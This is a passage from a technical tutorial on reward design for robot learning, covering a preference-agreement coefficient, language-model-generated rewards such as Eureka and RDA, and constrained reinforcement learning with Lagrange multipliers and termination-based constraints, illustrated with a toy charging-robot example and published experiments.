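Both methods still require the designer to know what the robot will do under each draft, which usually means training the robot. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a check that needs no training. Someone who knows the task compares recorded runs in pairs and picks the better one in each. A program then calculates each run's return under the draft reward and measures how often the returns agree with the person's choices.

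The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that are tied only for the person. If none of 15 pairs is tied and the reward ranks 12 of them in the same order as the person, the coefficient is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6.

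Suppose the charging robot's designer prefers the detour to the shortcut on both maps. A penalty of 4 ranks the two routes correctly on the 8-step map but not on the 14-step map, so its coefficient is 0. A penalty of 6 ranks them correctly on both, so its coefficient is 1. The designer can see this without training a robot. But if all the pairs come from the 8-step map, a penalty of 4 also scores 1, and the check misses its error on the 14-step map.

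Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps in practice by asking 11 practitioners to tune the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight terms. All the participants watched 15 pairs of runs labeled with an expert's preferences, and whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new return of every run. Six of them also saw the coefficient.

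The researchers then trained landers with each participant's final weights. In the group that saw the coefficient, an average of 63% of test landings touched the pad, compared with 20% in the other group. The participants who saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower, but they changed the weights almost as often, 44 times on average compared with 50 in the other group.

The difference in landings is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. In the group of five without the coefficient, the average and its standard error were both 0.20. With five results between 0 and 1, that is possible only if one participant's reward led to a landing almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more participant's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

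Since people still needed over 40 attempts, Muslimani and colleagues also had an algorithm adjust the weights to raise the coefficient directly. The coefficient jumps whenever two runs change places, so a learning algorithm has no slope to follow. Their modified version, Soft-TAC, therefore replaces each pair's contribution with a smooth curve, tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the preferred run and the other run, and α sets how steep the curve is.

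With the rewards it learned from 148 of the expert's comparisons, 70% of landings touched the pad. The usual method for learning rewards from comparisons, which minimizes cross-entropy, reached 50%, but the difference could be due to chance. Learned weights thus did better than the weights most participants chose without help, but worse than Lunar Lander's standard reward, which reached 100%.

The two learning methods differ most in how they treat comparisons that the reward gets badly wrong. These pairs strongly affect the weights under cross-entropy but have hardly any effect under Soft-TAC, because its curve flattens out. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the researchers learned the weight on progress along the track from 1,429 pairs of laps, always preferring the faster lap. Cross-entropy lowered the weight from the game's default of 1 to 0.5, because the pairs it got wrong cancelled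 out the rest, while Soft-TAC raised it to 7. Cars trained with the Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 276.0 for the default reward and 277.7 for cross-entropy.

Ignoring pairs that the reward keeps misranking is useful if they come from human error, but risky if they come from a missing term. Suppose the charging robot's reward has no term for charging while wet, and the designer consistently prefers runs in which a wet robot dries off first. Adjusting the weights may not reproduce that preference, and a method that discounts badly ranked pairs may then treat the drying rule as noise. Muslimani and colleagues assume that the available terms can describe what the designer wants. When they can't, the designer should look closely at the pairs that remain misranked after training, because they may reveal which term is missing.

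### Eureka and its successors

A language model can draft a reward function in seconds, and a computer can train robots on many drafts at once. If people are bad at tuning rewards, it is natural to let the model do it.

Automated search for rewards is older than language models. In the 2009 paper that introduced the Hungry Thirsty task, Singh, Lewis and Barto searched exhaustively through rewards and kept the one whose agent performed best. That is feasible for four numbers, but not for a program with ten terms and twenty constants. Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues released in 2023, made the search practical by using a language model to propose the programs. It works in rounds:

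1. The language model receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulator, and writes a batch of reward functions.
2. The system trains a separate policy with each one.
3. It scores the policies with the task metric and keeps the reward whose policy did best.
4. It gives the model a summary of how each term of that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

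In its original form, Eureka trained 16 policies per round for five rounds. Nobody has to watch the robot, but somebody has to supply the task metric, because the search keeps whatever scores best on it. This may be simple for opening a door, but if a task has several requirements, the designer has to combine them in the metric, which is the same problem as combining them in a hand-written reward.

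Since 2023, researchers have published many variations on this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark for running them under the same conditions. The paper compares six published methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. A typical search had five rounds of eight rewards each and trained 40 policies.

One round of Eureka, for a task in which a robot arm had to press a button, shows how much the drafts can differ. All eight reward functions ran without errors, and a policy was trained with each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Some of that spread may be luck, because each reward had only one training run, but a designer would still take a considerable risk by asking the model for a single reward and using it unchecked.

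Most of the methods performed about equally well. The developers also tested 30 individual refinements, such as giving the model tips on reward design or keeping a larger population of drafts, and only four clearly helped.

Whether revising a reward is better than drafting more of them depends on the task. The developers had Eureka write 16 rewards in total and varied the number of rounds, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. On seven of ten tasks with a robot arm, the arrangement made little difference, or none distinguishable from chance. On the other three, which included inserting a peg and opening a drawer, a single round did worst, so feedback helped.

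More rounds brought diminishing returns. The developers think this is probably because later revisions mainly change the coefficients of a weighted sum rather than its structure. As further evidence, they measured how far the best reward in each round was from the benchmark's own reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent and random rewards score about 0.65. On the arm tasks, this distance was between 0.2 and 0.3, and it rose by at most 0.06 over five rounds. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a reward can change a lot while staying the same distance from the benchmark's.

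If the explanation is right, a language model in this loop adjusts weights much as the human designers did for Lunar Lander, only faster and over more trials. Faster tuning helps only if good weights exist, and none do when the sum has the wrong terms, as it did for the drying rule.

### How often generated rewards fail

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted failures among the rewards that two systems, Eureka and URDP, wrote for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. URDP, the later method, uses a statistical search to set the weights.

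| Outcome of training with the reward | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| The hand learns nothing useful | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| The hand earns high reward but fails the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

In one task, two hands have to lift a pot. The language model included the pot's upward speed as a reward term, which seems relevant to lifting, but the speed fluctuates so much during contact that training collapsed and the hands learned nothing. In another task, the hands have to open a pair of scissors. The model wrote a reward for the scissors being open, and the hands held them slightly open and collected the reward for the rest of the run. The model had made the same mistake as P25.

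These percentages cover all the rewards the systems wrote, including those they later rejected. A search that trains a policy on each draft will discard most of the failures if the task metric exposes them. Yang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. They used a DeepSeek model throughout, so another model might have a different failure rate.

Yang and colleagues' own method selects which terms to include in the reward. On a set of training tasks, they repeatedly varied the weights, trained policies, and recorded how success changed. They then estimated which terms affect success and told the language model to leave out the rest. With 14 training tasks and six new test tasks, the model's rewards achieved an average success rate of 0.85 on the new tasks without revision, compared with 0.09 when the model had to infer from the task description which terms mattered.

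That contrast suggests that language models choose terms that sound relevant, and that someone has to measure whether they are. This takes a lot of compute because it means training many policies, but the results can be used for several tasks.

A weak test can also make a flawed draft reward look sound. While developing BIRD, its researchers added a check that each reward scored an expert's run higher than a random one. The check rejected none of about 600 rewards, since an expert's run is easy to tell from a random one. The charging robot's penalty of 4 would also pass a comparison with random wandering. Its flaw appears only when the comparison includes the shortcut through the lava.

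### High scores for strange behaviour

Rewards written by language models often lead to higher success rates than rewards written by people. Lee and colleagues tested their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), on 12 tasks with robot arms and four with a humanoid. They compared it with Eureka and with the benchmarks' human-written rewards. They recorded whether the robot achieved the goal and had a vision-language model rate how closely each video matched the instructions.

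| Reward | Arms: success | Arms: follows instructions | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, with shaping | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Robots that reached the goal in the arm tasks also followed the instructions, but in the humanoid tasks a robot could reach the goal without following them. In one humanoid task, the robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target instead. The success metric only checks where the package ends up, so the throw counted as a success and Eureka's search had no basis for rejecting it.

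To fix this, RDA breaks the instruction into subtasks and uses a vision-language model to score videos of the trained robot on each one and describe what went wrong. Another prompt then revises the reward. In the package task, the robot soon reached the target every time, but it did so by leaning its body against the box. Its score for following instructions was only 0.30. RDA detected that the hands were barely touching the box, so it multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the contact of whichever hand was touching less. By the end of the search, the score had risen to 0.68.

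This revision changes the structure of the reward, not just a coefficient. In a plain sum, the robot can make up for a missing hand by pushing faster. When the hand-contact and forward-motion terms are multiplied instead, pushing without both hands earns nothing. The model has in effect written a rule that forward motion counts only if both hands are on the box, which a designer could have stated from the start.

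Multiplying rewards doesn't fix the problem with bonuses for partial progress. In one task, the humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into a basket. The reward for catching kept the robot from trying throws, much as the reward for holding the brick kept Popov and colleagues' arm from stacking it.

The gain in following instructions is also somewhat uncertain. One vision-language model guided RDA's search and another evaluated the results, so they may make the same mistakes. BIRD's developers compared a vision-language model's ratings with benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For the best policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.42 on average, almost twice as much as human ratings did. Where the benchmark score is misleading, the difference isn't necessarily the model's error. But if a search relies on a model whose ratings become less accurate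 as the robot improves, the search will have trouble distinguishing good policies from very good ones.

To check the behaviour behind high scores, two of BIRD's developers also rated 257 video clips, without knowing which method had produced each one, for whether the robot had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. Their ratings of completion closely matched the benchmark scores on the simpler arm tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.36 for robots that assist a patient and 0.26 for walking and crawling humanoids.

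Of the 67 walking and crawling policies, nine earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward. The raters found all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed. To rule out training as the only cause, the developers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much reward. The benchmark's reward, which people had written, multiplies scores for posture, speed and low effort. Multiplying the scores didn't prevent the problem here either, because none of them measures whether the gait is normal.

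Two raters, both involved in the research, are too few to settle what counts as natural, and they agreed much less about naturalness than about whether the robot had completed the task. A larger panel would probably still have judged a hop with the robot facing backwards to be unnatural. The two raters gave almost every humanoid clip the lowest possible rating for naturalness, whatever its score. The ratings therefore show only that a high score didn't mean the robot walked normally, not that higher scores make behaviour stranger.

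In other cases, the fault isn't a matter of taste. In one task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm. A policy from one of the searches earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, even though at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward includes terms for contact force, but they are only part of a total, and over 1,000 steps the robot earned enough from the other terms to keep a high score. A limit on the force at each step would have ruled the policy out, whatever its total reward.

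## Constraints with explicit limits

A designer who wants a robot never to press too hard on a patient's arm can set a limit on the force instead of subtracting a weighted penalty for it. The reward then covers only what the robot should do as much as possible, and every other requirement becomes a limit. An algorithm works out the penalties needed to keep the robot within the limits the designer chose.

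### One return and several limits

The usual model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds cost functions C₁ to C_K to an ordinary Markov decision process, along with a limit d for each. A cost function gives a number at every step, as a reward function does. If J_R(π) is the average return of policy π and J_k(π) is its average discounted total of the k-th cost, the problem is to

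maximize J_R(π), subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k

A policy is feasible if it stays within all the limits, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest return. No gain in reward makes up for exceeding a limit, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough gain makes up for any amount of lava. The robot also earns nothing by staying further below a limit than it has to.

For the charging robot, the reward is 10 for charging and the cost is 1 for touching lava. The limit might be lava on at most 1% of runs. A robot that always takes the shortcut breaks this limit on both maps, however much charging is worth. (A limit on charging while wet works the same way, but the state still has to include the wet bit.)

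### How the algorithm finds the penalty

Roy and colleagues, whose grid search found no working weights for three requirements, trained the same kind of game character with a Lagrangian method. It combines the reward, the costs and the limits in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ₁(J₁(π) − d₁) − … − λ_K(J_K(π) − d_K)

Each λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts but never lets fall below 0. Training changes the policy to make L larger and the multipliers to make L smaller, in a repeating cycle:

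1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm, using the reward R − λ₁C₁ − … − λ_K C_K.
3. Compare each cost with its limit and change the multiplier to λ + β(J − d), or to 0 if that is negative. β sets the size of the change.

If a cost is above its limit, J − d is positive and its multiplier rises. If the cost is below its limit, the multiplier falls, which gives the reward and the other limits more relative weight in training. In step 2, the robot trains on a plain composite reward that uses the multipliers as weights.

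This example uses the 14-step map without wind, a limit of 1% of runs and β = 1, and assumes that step 2 always finds the best policy for the current multiplier. The robot takes the detour once the multiplier exceeds 5.28, the same threshold as with a fixed penalty.

| Round | Multiplier | Route | Runs with lava | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | shortcut | 100% | +0.99 |
| 2 | 0.99 | shortcut | 100% | +0.99 |
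| … | … | shortcut | 100% | +0.99 |
| 6 | 4.95 | shortcut | 100% | +0.99 |
| 7 | 5.94 | detour | 0% | −0.01 |

On the 8-step map, the robot switches to the detour after three rounds, when the multiplier reaches 2.97. If the reward for charging is 20 instead of 10, the robot switches after eleven rounds on the 14-step map. The designer would have to find a new fixed penalty for each of these cases, but can keep the 1% limit in all of them, although the robot does have to train again.

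From 5.94, the multiplier falls by 0.01 per round until it drops below 5.28. The robot then takes the shortcut for one round, and the multiplier jumps back up. From then on, the robot crosses lava in one round in every hundred, which is the 1% that the limit allows.

Real training is less regular, because the policy changes gradually and the program measures costs on a sample of runs. Roy and colleagues updated their multipliers every 2,000 steps, using only data from those steps. When they updated more often and included data from older policies, the multipliers overshot.

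### Limits in units of behaviour

A cost can be any number, so a limit on it isn't necessarily easier to choose than a weight. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who first had to train a robot without constraints to see what costs were typical. Their own solution is to use only indicator costs, which are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. Dividing the discounted total of such a cost by 1 + γ + γ² + … gives the share of time the robot spends on that behaviour, with early steps counting for more. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a long run, the divisor is 10, so the limit "in lava at most 1% of the time" becomes d = 0.1.

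The designer can therefore set a limit as a percentage and know what it means, but must choose carefully what it is a percentage of. Suppose the charging robot takes the shortcut once and the 14-step detour seven times. It spends one of its 102 steps in lava, which meets a limit of 1% of steps, but it touches lava in one run out of eight. If each touch causes damage, the limit should apply to the percentage of runs that touch lava.

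*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses two kinds of limit for walking robots. One restricts how often an event happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range. The other restricts the average of a physical quantity, such as how fast the feet slide while touching the ground.

Neither kind of constraint automatically prevents a single extreme event. A robot that presses on a patient's arm with 3,000 newtons for one step and doesn't touch it for the other 999 applies an average of 3 newtons, and exceeds any sensible force limit on only 0.1% of steps. Kim and colleagues point out that a limit of zero is hard to meet when the robot's actions are partly random, so they used 2.5% for most of their limits on events. A 2.5% limit may be strict enough for joint angles, but it would allow 25 such presses in a thousand steps.

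### Five limits and a goal

Roy and colleagues first imposed their limits one at a time. In runs of 3 million steps, the character met each limit and also reached the goal, though staying out of lava slowed its learning more than a limit on jumping did. They then imposed all five together:

| Behaviour | Allowed share of time |
|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |
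| In lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Below the minimum energy level | 1% |

Over these runs of 10 million steps, the character learned to obey all five limits but failed completely at reaching the goal. It settled into a trivial behaviour that broke no rule, and it could hardly try anything else without breaking one. The charging robot had the same problem when the lava penalty was so high that it never left its starting tile.

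Part of the explanation is a safeguard that Roy and colleagues had added to the multipliers. A multiplier grows for as long as the policy breaks its limit, and very large multipliers make training unstable. They therefore normalized the weights so that those on the five costs and the main reward always add up to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The algorithm adjusts the z values, while a₀ is a fixed number that reserves a share for the main reward. If all five z values are 3 higher than a₀, the main reward gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 5e³), or about 1%. So while the character is still breaking several rules, it has almost no incentive to move towards the goal.

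To fix this, Roy and colleagues added a sixth limit, which required the character to reach the goal in at least 99% of runs. While the success rate was below 99%, the weight on success rose, like the multiplier for any other unmet limit. The character then met all the requirements and reached the goal. It learned much faster when the program also applied the success multiplier to the main reward, because the main reward includes shaping.

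The results are averages over five training runs. Each run was more than three times as long as a single run in the grid search, but took only about 1% of the steps used by the whole search for three requirements. The method also worked on a much larger map with buildings, uneven ground and devices that throw the character into the air. Training there, with four limits and a required success rate of 80%, took up to 50 million steps.

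The designer still had to choose, among other things, the percentages and how fast the multipliers should change. Somebody also had to notice that the character was satisfying every constraint without doing anything useful.

### A limit that the robot can meet by tossing a coin

In the strongest wind, with a 40% chance of lava on the 14-step detour, no fixed penalty made the charging robot take the detour. Suppose the designer now drops the penalty and allows lava on at most 40% of runs, which is exactly what the detour needs. Two policies use up the whole allowance:

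| Policy | Runs with lava | Runs with charging | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour every time | 40% | 100% | 2.29 |
| Toss a biased coin, then take the shortcut (40%) or stay put (60%) | 40% | 40% | 2.62 |

The coin-tosser has the higher return, so it is the better policy for the problem as the designer stated it. It is also the best of all the policies that may toss a coin at the start. The shortcut earns 6.56 for each run with lava, while the detour earns 2.29 / 0.4 = 5.72, so the robot earns the most within the limit by using its whole lava allowance on the shortcut.

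An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Roy and colleagues note, citing a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, that this isn't always true when costs are limited. A limit on average cost doesn't restrict how the cost is spread over runs, so the robot can stay below the limit on some runs and exceed it on others.

The same thing can happen across maps. Suppose there is no wind, and one run in ten uses the 14-step map while the rest use the 8-step map. If lava is allowed on 10% of runs, the best policy is to cross it only on the 14-step map, and to do so every time, because the shortcut saves more on that map. This policy meets the limit on average, but anyone whose robot always runs on the 14-step map will see it cross lava on every run.

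Lagrangian training doesn't avoid the problem, because at every moment it is training on some fixed penalty. To see which penalty it moves towards, write the limit as a discounted total, 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.324. For each multiplier, take the highest value of L that any policy can reach:

| Multiplier | Best option | Its return minus the penalty | Highest L (adding 0.324λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | shortcut | 1.70 | 3.65 |
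| 8.1 | shortcut and staying put tie | 0 | 2.62 |
| 10 | staying put | 0 | 3.24 |

Training adjusts the multiplier to make L small, which moves it toward 8.1. The value there, 2.62, equals the coin-tosser's return. This is an example of duality, in which searching for the right penalty and searching for the best mixture of policies give the same answer. At 8.1, the detour is worth −0.34 after the penalty, compared with 0 for the other two options, so training doesn't favor it. The Lagrangian method can find a suitable penalty if there is one, but it can't reach an option that isn't the best under any penalty.

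Adjusting the multiplier may not even produce a robot that chooses at random. With β = 1, the multiplier rises by 0.6 after a round of shortcuts and falls by 0.4 after a round of staying put, so the robot averages two rounds of shortcuts for every three of staying put. This gives the required average of 40%, but a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that either always crosses lava or never moves.

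Discounting the costs also lets a robot meet the cost limit by delaying harm, because later harm counts for less. Imagine a robot that sets out on the shortcut with a probability of 6.25% at each step and otherwise waits. It waits 15 steps on average, and its discounted lava and reward are the same as the coin-tosser's, 0.324 and 2.62. But if runs have no time limit, it eventually touches lava on every one. Roy and colleagues avoid this problem when they adjust their multipliers, because they count every recorded step equally.

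### Limits that exclude the coin toss

The designer wanted the robot to charge, but the limit on lava didn't require it to. The success constraint that helped Roy and colleagues' character also helps here. If the robot must charge on every run and may touch lava on at most 40% of runs, only the detour meets both constraints.

The algorithm then has a second multiplier, which acts as a bonus for charging. With a lava penalty of 9 and a bonus of 1, the detour is worth 0.37, the shortcut 0.27 and staying put 0. The bonus works only if it doesn't shrink with delay. A discounted bonus would scale up the existing reward for charging, and no penalty would work with that reward, however large the reward was. So the success constraint measures whether the robot ever charges, which the original sum did not.

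The designer could also apply the percentage only to runs that end in charging. Requiring that the robot touch lava on at most 40% of those runs rules out the coin-tosser, which touches lava on every run in which it charges.

A third option is to apply the limit to each run's risk separately. If the chance of lava must be at most 40% however the coin lands, the robot can never take the shortcut, and the detour is its best remaining option. Adjusting one penalty until the average risk is right doesn't enforce this limit, because the program has to check the risk after the coin toss.

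The strictest version is a worst-case limit, under which no run may touch lava. In this wind, the robot can obey it only by staying put, as it did when the penalty was very large. A less strict version gives each run a budget, such as two touches of lava. The robot then needs to remember how much of the budget it has used, much as it needed to remember being wet. Roy and colleagues gave their character such information, including how often it had broken each rule so far in the run and how much time was left.

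### Walking robots with few reward terms

Engineers have used constraints to train real robots as well as game characters. Kim and colleagues trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one humanoid, weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms. Their reward had three terms: following the commanded speed and direction, using little torque, and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints covered everything else, including joint ranges, body contact, gait and how high the feet should lift.

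"Interior-point Policy Optimization under Constraints" adds a logarithmic barrier, log(d − J)/t, to the objective for each constraint instead of using a Lagrange multiplier. Here J is the policy's expected cost, d is the limit on that cost, and t sets how steep the barrier is. When the cost is well below its limit, the barrier hardly changes and has little effect on the policy. As the cost approaches the limit, the barrier falls steeply and pushes the policy back toward lower cost.

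To move from one robot to another, the researchers changed only one of the three reward coefficients, the one for torque, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.03 even after they had corrected for the robot's mass. They also adjusted some of the limits. For example, a foot clearance of 7 centimetres is too much for a small robot. Limits are easier to change than weights because an engineer can take them from the robot's dimensions or motor specifications, although the researchers set two of them after looking at training logs.

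Kim and colleagues tested the controllers on two real four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, on stairs, slippery hills and unstable planks. Raibo climbed slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second. In about 25 minutes of outdoor sensor data, Raibo violated its limits on joint angle, speed and torque at rates of 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2%, all well below the permitted 2.5%.

They also compared their method with a hand-tuned reward of twelve terms, which they had adjusted laboriously for Raibo:

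| Controller | Robot | Error in following commands | Torque used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve hand-tuned reward terms | Raibo | 0.359 | 30.8 |
| Three reward terms and constraints | Raibo | 0.498 | 24.8 |
| The same, with a different formula for following commands | Raibo | 0.367 | 29.5 |
| The same, with the different formula | Anymal C | 0.547 | 60.3 |

Constraints didn't produce a better controller for Raibo, the robot on which the engineers had tuned the reward by hand. The controller trained with the hand-tuned reward followed commands better than the original constrained version. The two were about equal once the constrained version used the same type of formula, which required new coefficients.

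The difference appeared when they reused both methods on Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy with differently shaped legs. The only change to the coefficients was an automatic correction for mass. The controller with constraints still followed commands reasonably well, while the one with the hand-tuned reward did much worse and held the robot's hips in unusual positions. The sizes of its reward terms had changed with the robot, so the old weights no longer balanced them. An engineer could presumably have retuned the weights for Anymal C, but the constraints were meant to avoid that work.

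A smaller example shows roughly how much work that is. Kim and colleagues started with a simulated robot that bumped its body, slid its feet and had the wrong gait, and fixed the faults one at a time. This took nine rounds of training with penalties and three with constraints, one for each fault. With penalties, a weight of 10,000 on sliding slowed the robot down, so they reduced it to 1,000. The penalty for the wrong gait then made the feet slide more again. Kim and colleagues supported constraints and chose every weight themselves, so the nine rounds illustrate the work but don't measure how long engineers usually take.

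### Ending the reward when the robot breaks a rule

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart et al., 2024) uses a simpler method called Constraints as Terminations. When the robot breaks a constraint, the program reduces all its future rewards as if the run had ended with probability δ. A worse violation gives a larger δ, up to a maximum that the designer sets for each constraint. The simulated run can continue, so the robot can still learn to recover.

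This method can get the charging robot to take the detour, which Lagrangian training can't. At q = 0.4, the shortcut is worth 6.561(1 − δ), the detour 2.288(1 − 0.4δ) and staying put 0, so the robot takes the detour if δ is above 0.76. Staying put is never the best choice, because breaking a rule can reduce the reward for charging to 0 but can't make it negative.

For the same reason, the designer gives up control over how often the robot may enter lava. The robot would take this detour even if the designer wanted it to enter lava on at most 1% of runs, and it would still set out if the wind blew it into lava on nine runs out of ten.

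Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 individual constraints. The maximum δ was 1 for collisions and hard foot impacts, while for the other constraints it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they set the maximum to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing. They attribute this to strict enforcement hindering the robot's exploration.

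In simulation on flat ground, the method earned more reward than N-P3O, their version of another constrained algorithm, and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time compared with 8%. They then tested the real robot on an obstacle course, with 160 attempts for each version:

| Version | Obstacles crossed | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Following commands is a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
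| Following commands is a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Following commands is a reward, and style rules always apply | 34.4% | 3.7% |

Most of the difference between the first two versions came from climbing stairs sideways. The first often did not attempt the climb and succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 85% for the second. As with the game character, making the task itself a constraint led the robot to attempt more, but here the robot also exceeded the torque limit more often.

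The third version failed because some of its rules conflicted with the task. One rule required the body to stay level, which a robot can't do while climbing onto a platform. In the other two versions, such rules applied only on flat ground. Chane-Sane and colleagues didn't compare any version with a hand-tuned reward, so their experiments don't show whether constraints did better than careful tuning would have.

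### A robot with no reward function

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) set the reward to 0 and described a robot's task entirely with constraints. The robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random pose. At the last step, each joint had to be within a thousandth of a radian or a thousandth of a metre of its target, and the body had to be level. Until then, the robot could move in any way, as long as it didn't fall over, hit the floor with its body or swing its legs too fast.

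With no reward, the multipliers are the only weights, so the algorithm sets the entire balance between the requirements. The weight on not falling over settled early, once the robot had learned to stay upright. The weight on keeping the body level rose until the middle of training, then fell as the robot learned to do this and the emphasis shifted to the other requirements.

For comparison, Ishihara and colleagues wrote five ordinary rewards, each combining a term for the pose with a penalty for falling. The simulated robot didn't learn to stand up properly with any of them, but it did when trained with only the pose and fall constraints. They don't claim that every reward function would fail, and five attempts are few compared with the 40 or more adjustments people made to the Lunar Lander reward. The real robot, trained with all the constraints, stood up from all 19 poses they tried.

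The constraints didn't hold exactly. In simulation, the robot's body touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero. Whether the robot learned the task also depended on the algorithm. Two Lagrangian algorithms succeeded, but a third failed, and so did Constraints as Terminations, which had worked well on Solo-12.

Constraints alone cannot express a goal such as "as fast as possible", because all policies within the limits count as equally good. For tasks with such a goal, Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining constraints with a reward.

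### Fixed weights and limits in simulated driving

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applied limits to a vision-language model that plans routes for a car. The model was trained with GRPO, a learning algorithm that makes several attempts from the same starting situation and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. GRPO divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, so the overall scale of the rewards doesn't matter.

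That division can interfere with the multipliers. If the program adds the reward and the weighted costs before dividing, each cost's effective weight is its multiplier times its own standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. The total depends on all the multipliers, so changing one also changes the effective weights of the reward and the other costs. Girgis and colleagues instead standardized the reward and each cost separately before combining them.

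They tested both versions on a task much like the charging robot's. An agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid with lava on 20% of the tiles and has to recharge its battery. The limit was 1% each for lava and low battery. When the program combined the terms before standardizing them, it drove both rates almost to zero, even though the multipliers were small. When it standardized the terms separately, the rates rose towards 1%, so the agent used more of what the designer's limits allowed.

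In the driving task, the limits required the car to avoid causing collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction in at least 99% of scenes. The benchmark's overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the car breaks one of these rules or runs a red light.

| Training | Overall score | Overall score, synthetic scenes | Stays on drivable area | Progress along the route |
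|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Fixed weights, four versions | 0.445–0.623 | 0.347–0.385 | 0.625–0.765 | 0.890–0.968 |
| Overall score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| Limits, with separate standardization | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |
| Limits, with an older Lagrangian algorithm | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |

All four versions with fixed weights made the model worse than before training. The car got further along its route but left the road more often. With limits, it covered less distance but obeyed the rules more often. The older algorithm did slightly better on the synthetic scenes, so the benefit seems to come more from the limits than from the new method.

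The hand-written rewards had little chance to do well, because the four versions used only two sets of weights, one with equal weights and one that put 0.8 on staying on the drivable area because the starting model was bad at it. A longer search might have found something better. The best constrained model also missed its targets on these test scenes, which are harder than normal driving. It stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of them and avoided causing a collision in 95.7%, compared with a training limit of 99%. All the experiments were in simulation.

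### Impossible limits and mistakes during training

A designer can easily set limits that no policy can satisfy together. If wind blows the robot into lava on 10% of its detours to the charger, the robot can't charge on every run and also enter lava on fewer than 5% of runs. Every policy breaks at least one of these limits, so at least one multiplier keeps rising.

Roy and colleagues tested this by telling their character never to touch the ground, then replacing that rule after 7.5 million steps with one it could obey. With ordinary multipliers, the penalty had grown so large that training broke down and performance collapsed, while training with normalized multipliers remained stable. Normalization keeps the weights within bounds, but a limit that the character can't meet still takes most of the weight away from everything else.

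A multiplier that never stops rising is a sign that the limit may be impossible to meet, though it doesn't prove it. Ishihara and colleagues saw the weights for pose, body contact and leg speed increase gradually throughout training and concluded that these requirements were hard for the robot to meet.

A logarithmic barrier is undefined when the cost is above the limit, as it usually is for an untrained robot. Kim and colleagues solve this by temporarily raising the limit to slightly above the robot's current cost. As the cost falls, the limit falls with it until it reaches the value the designer chose. If the robot can't meet that final limit, the temporary one stays above it, and the designer has to notice this.

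Even a reasonable limit doesn't protect the robot while it learns. In the first example, the charging robot crossed lava on every run for six rounds before the multiplier was high enough to stop it. Kim and colleagues don't consider this important for training in simulation, where no real robot can be damaged. A robot that learns in the real world needs some other protection. Chane-Sane and colleagues mention methods that replace an unsafe action with a safe one before the robot acts.

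After training, the multipliers have no effect, and the robot follows a fixed policy. Whether it stays within the limits depends on how closely the real world matches the simulation. A charging robot that trained with a 10% chance of touching lava on the detour will touch it on 30% of runs if the real wind is three times as likely to blow it off course.

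## Stating the task in temporal logic

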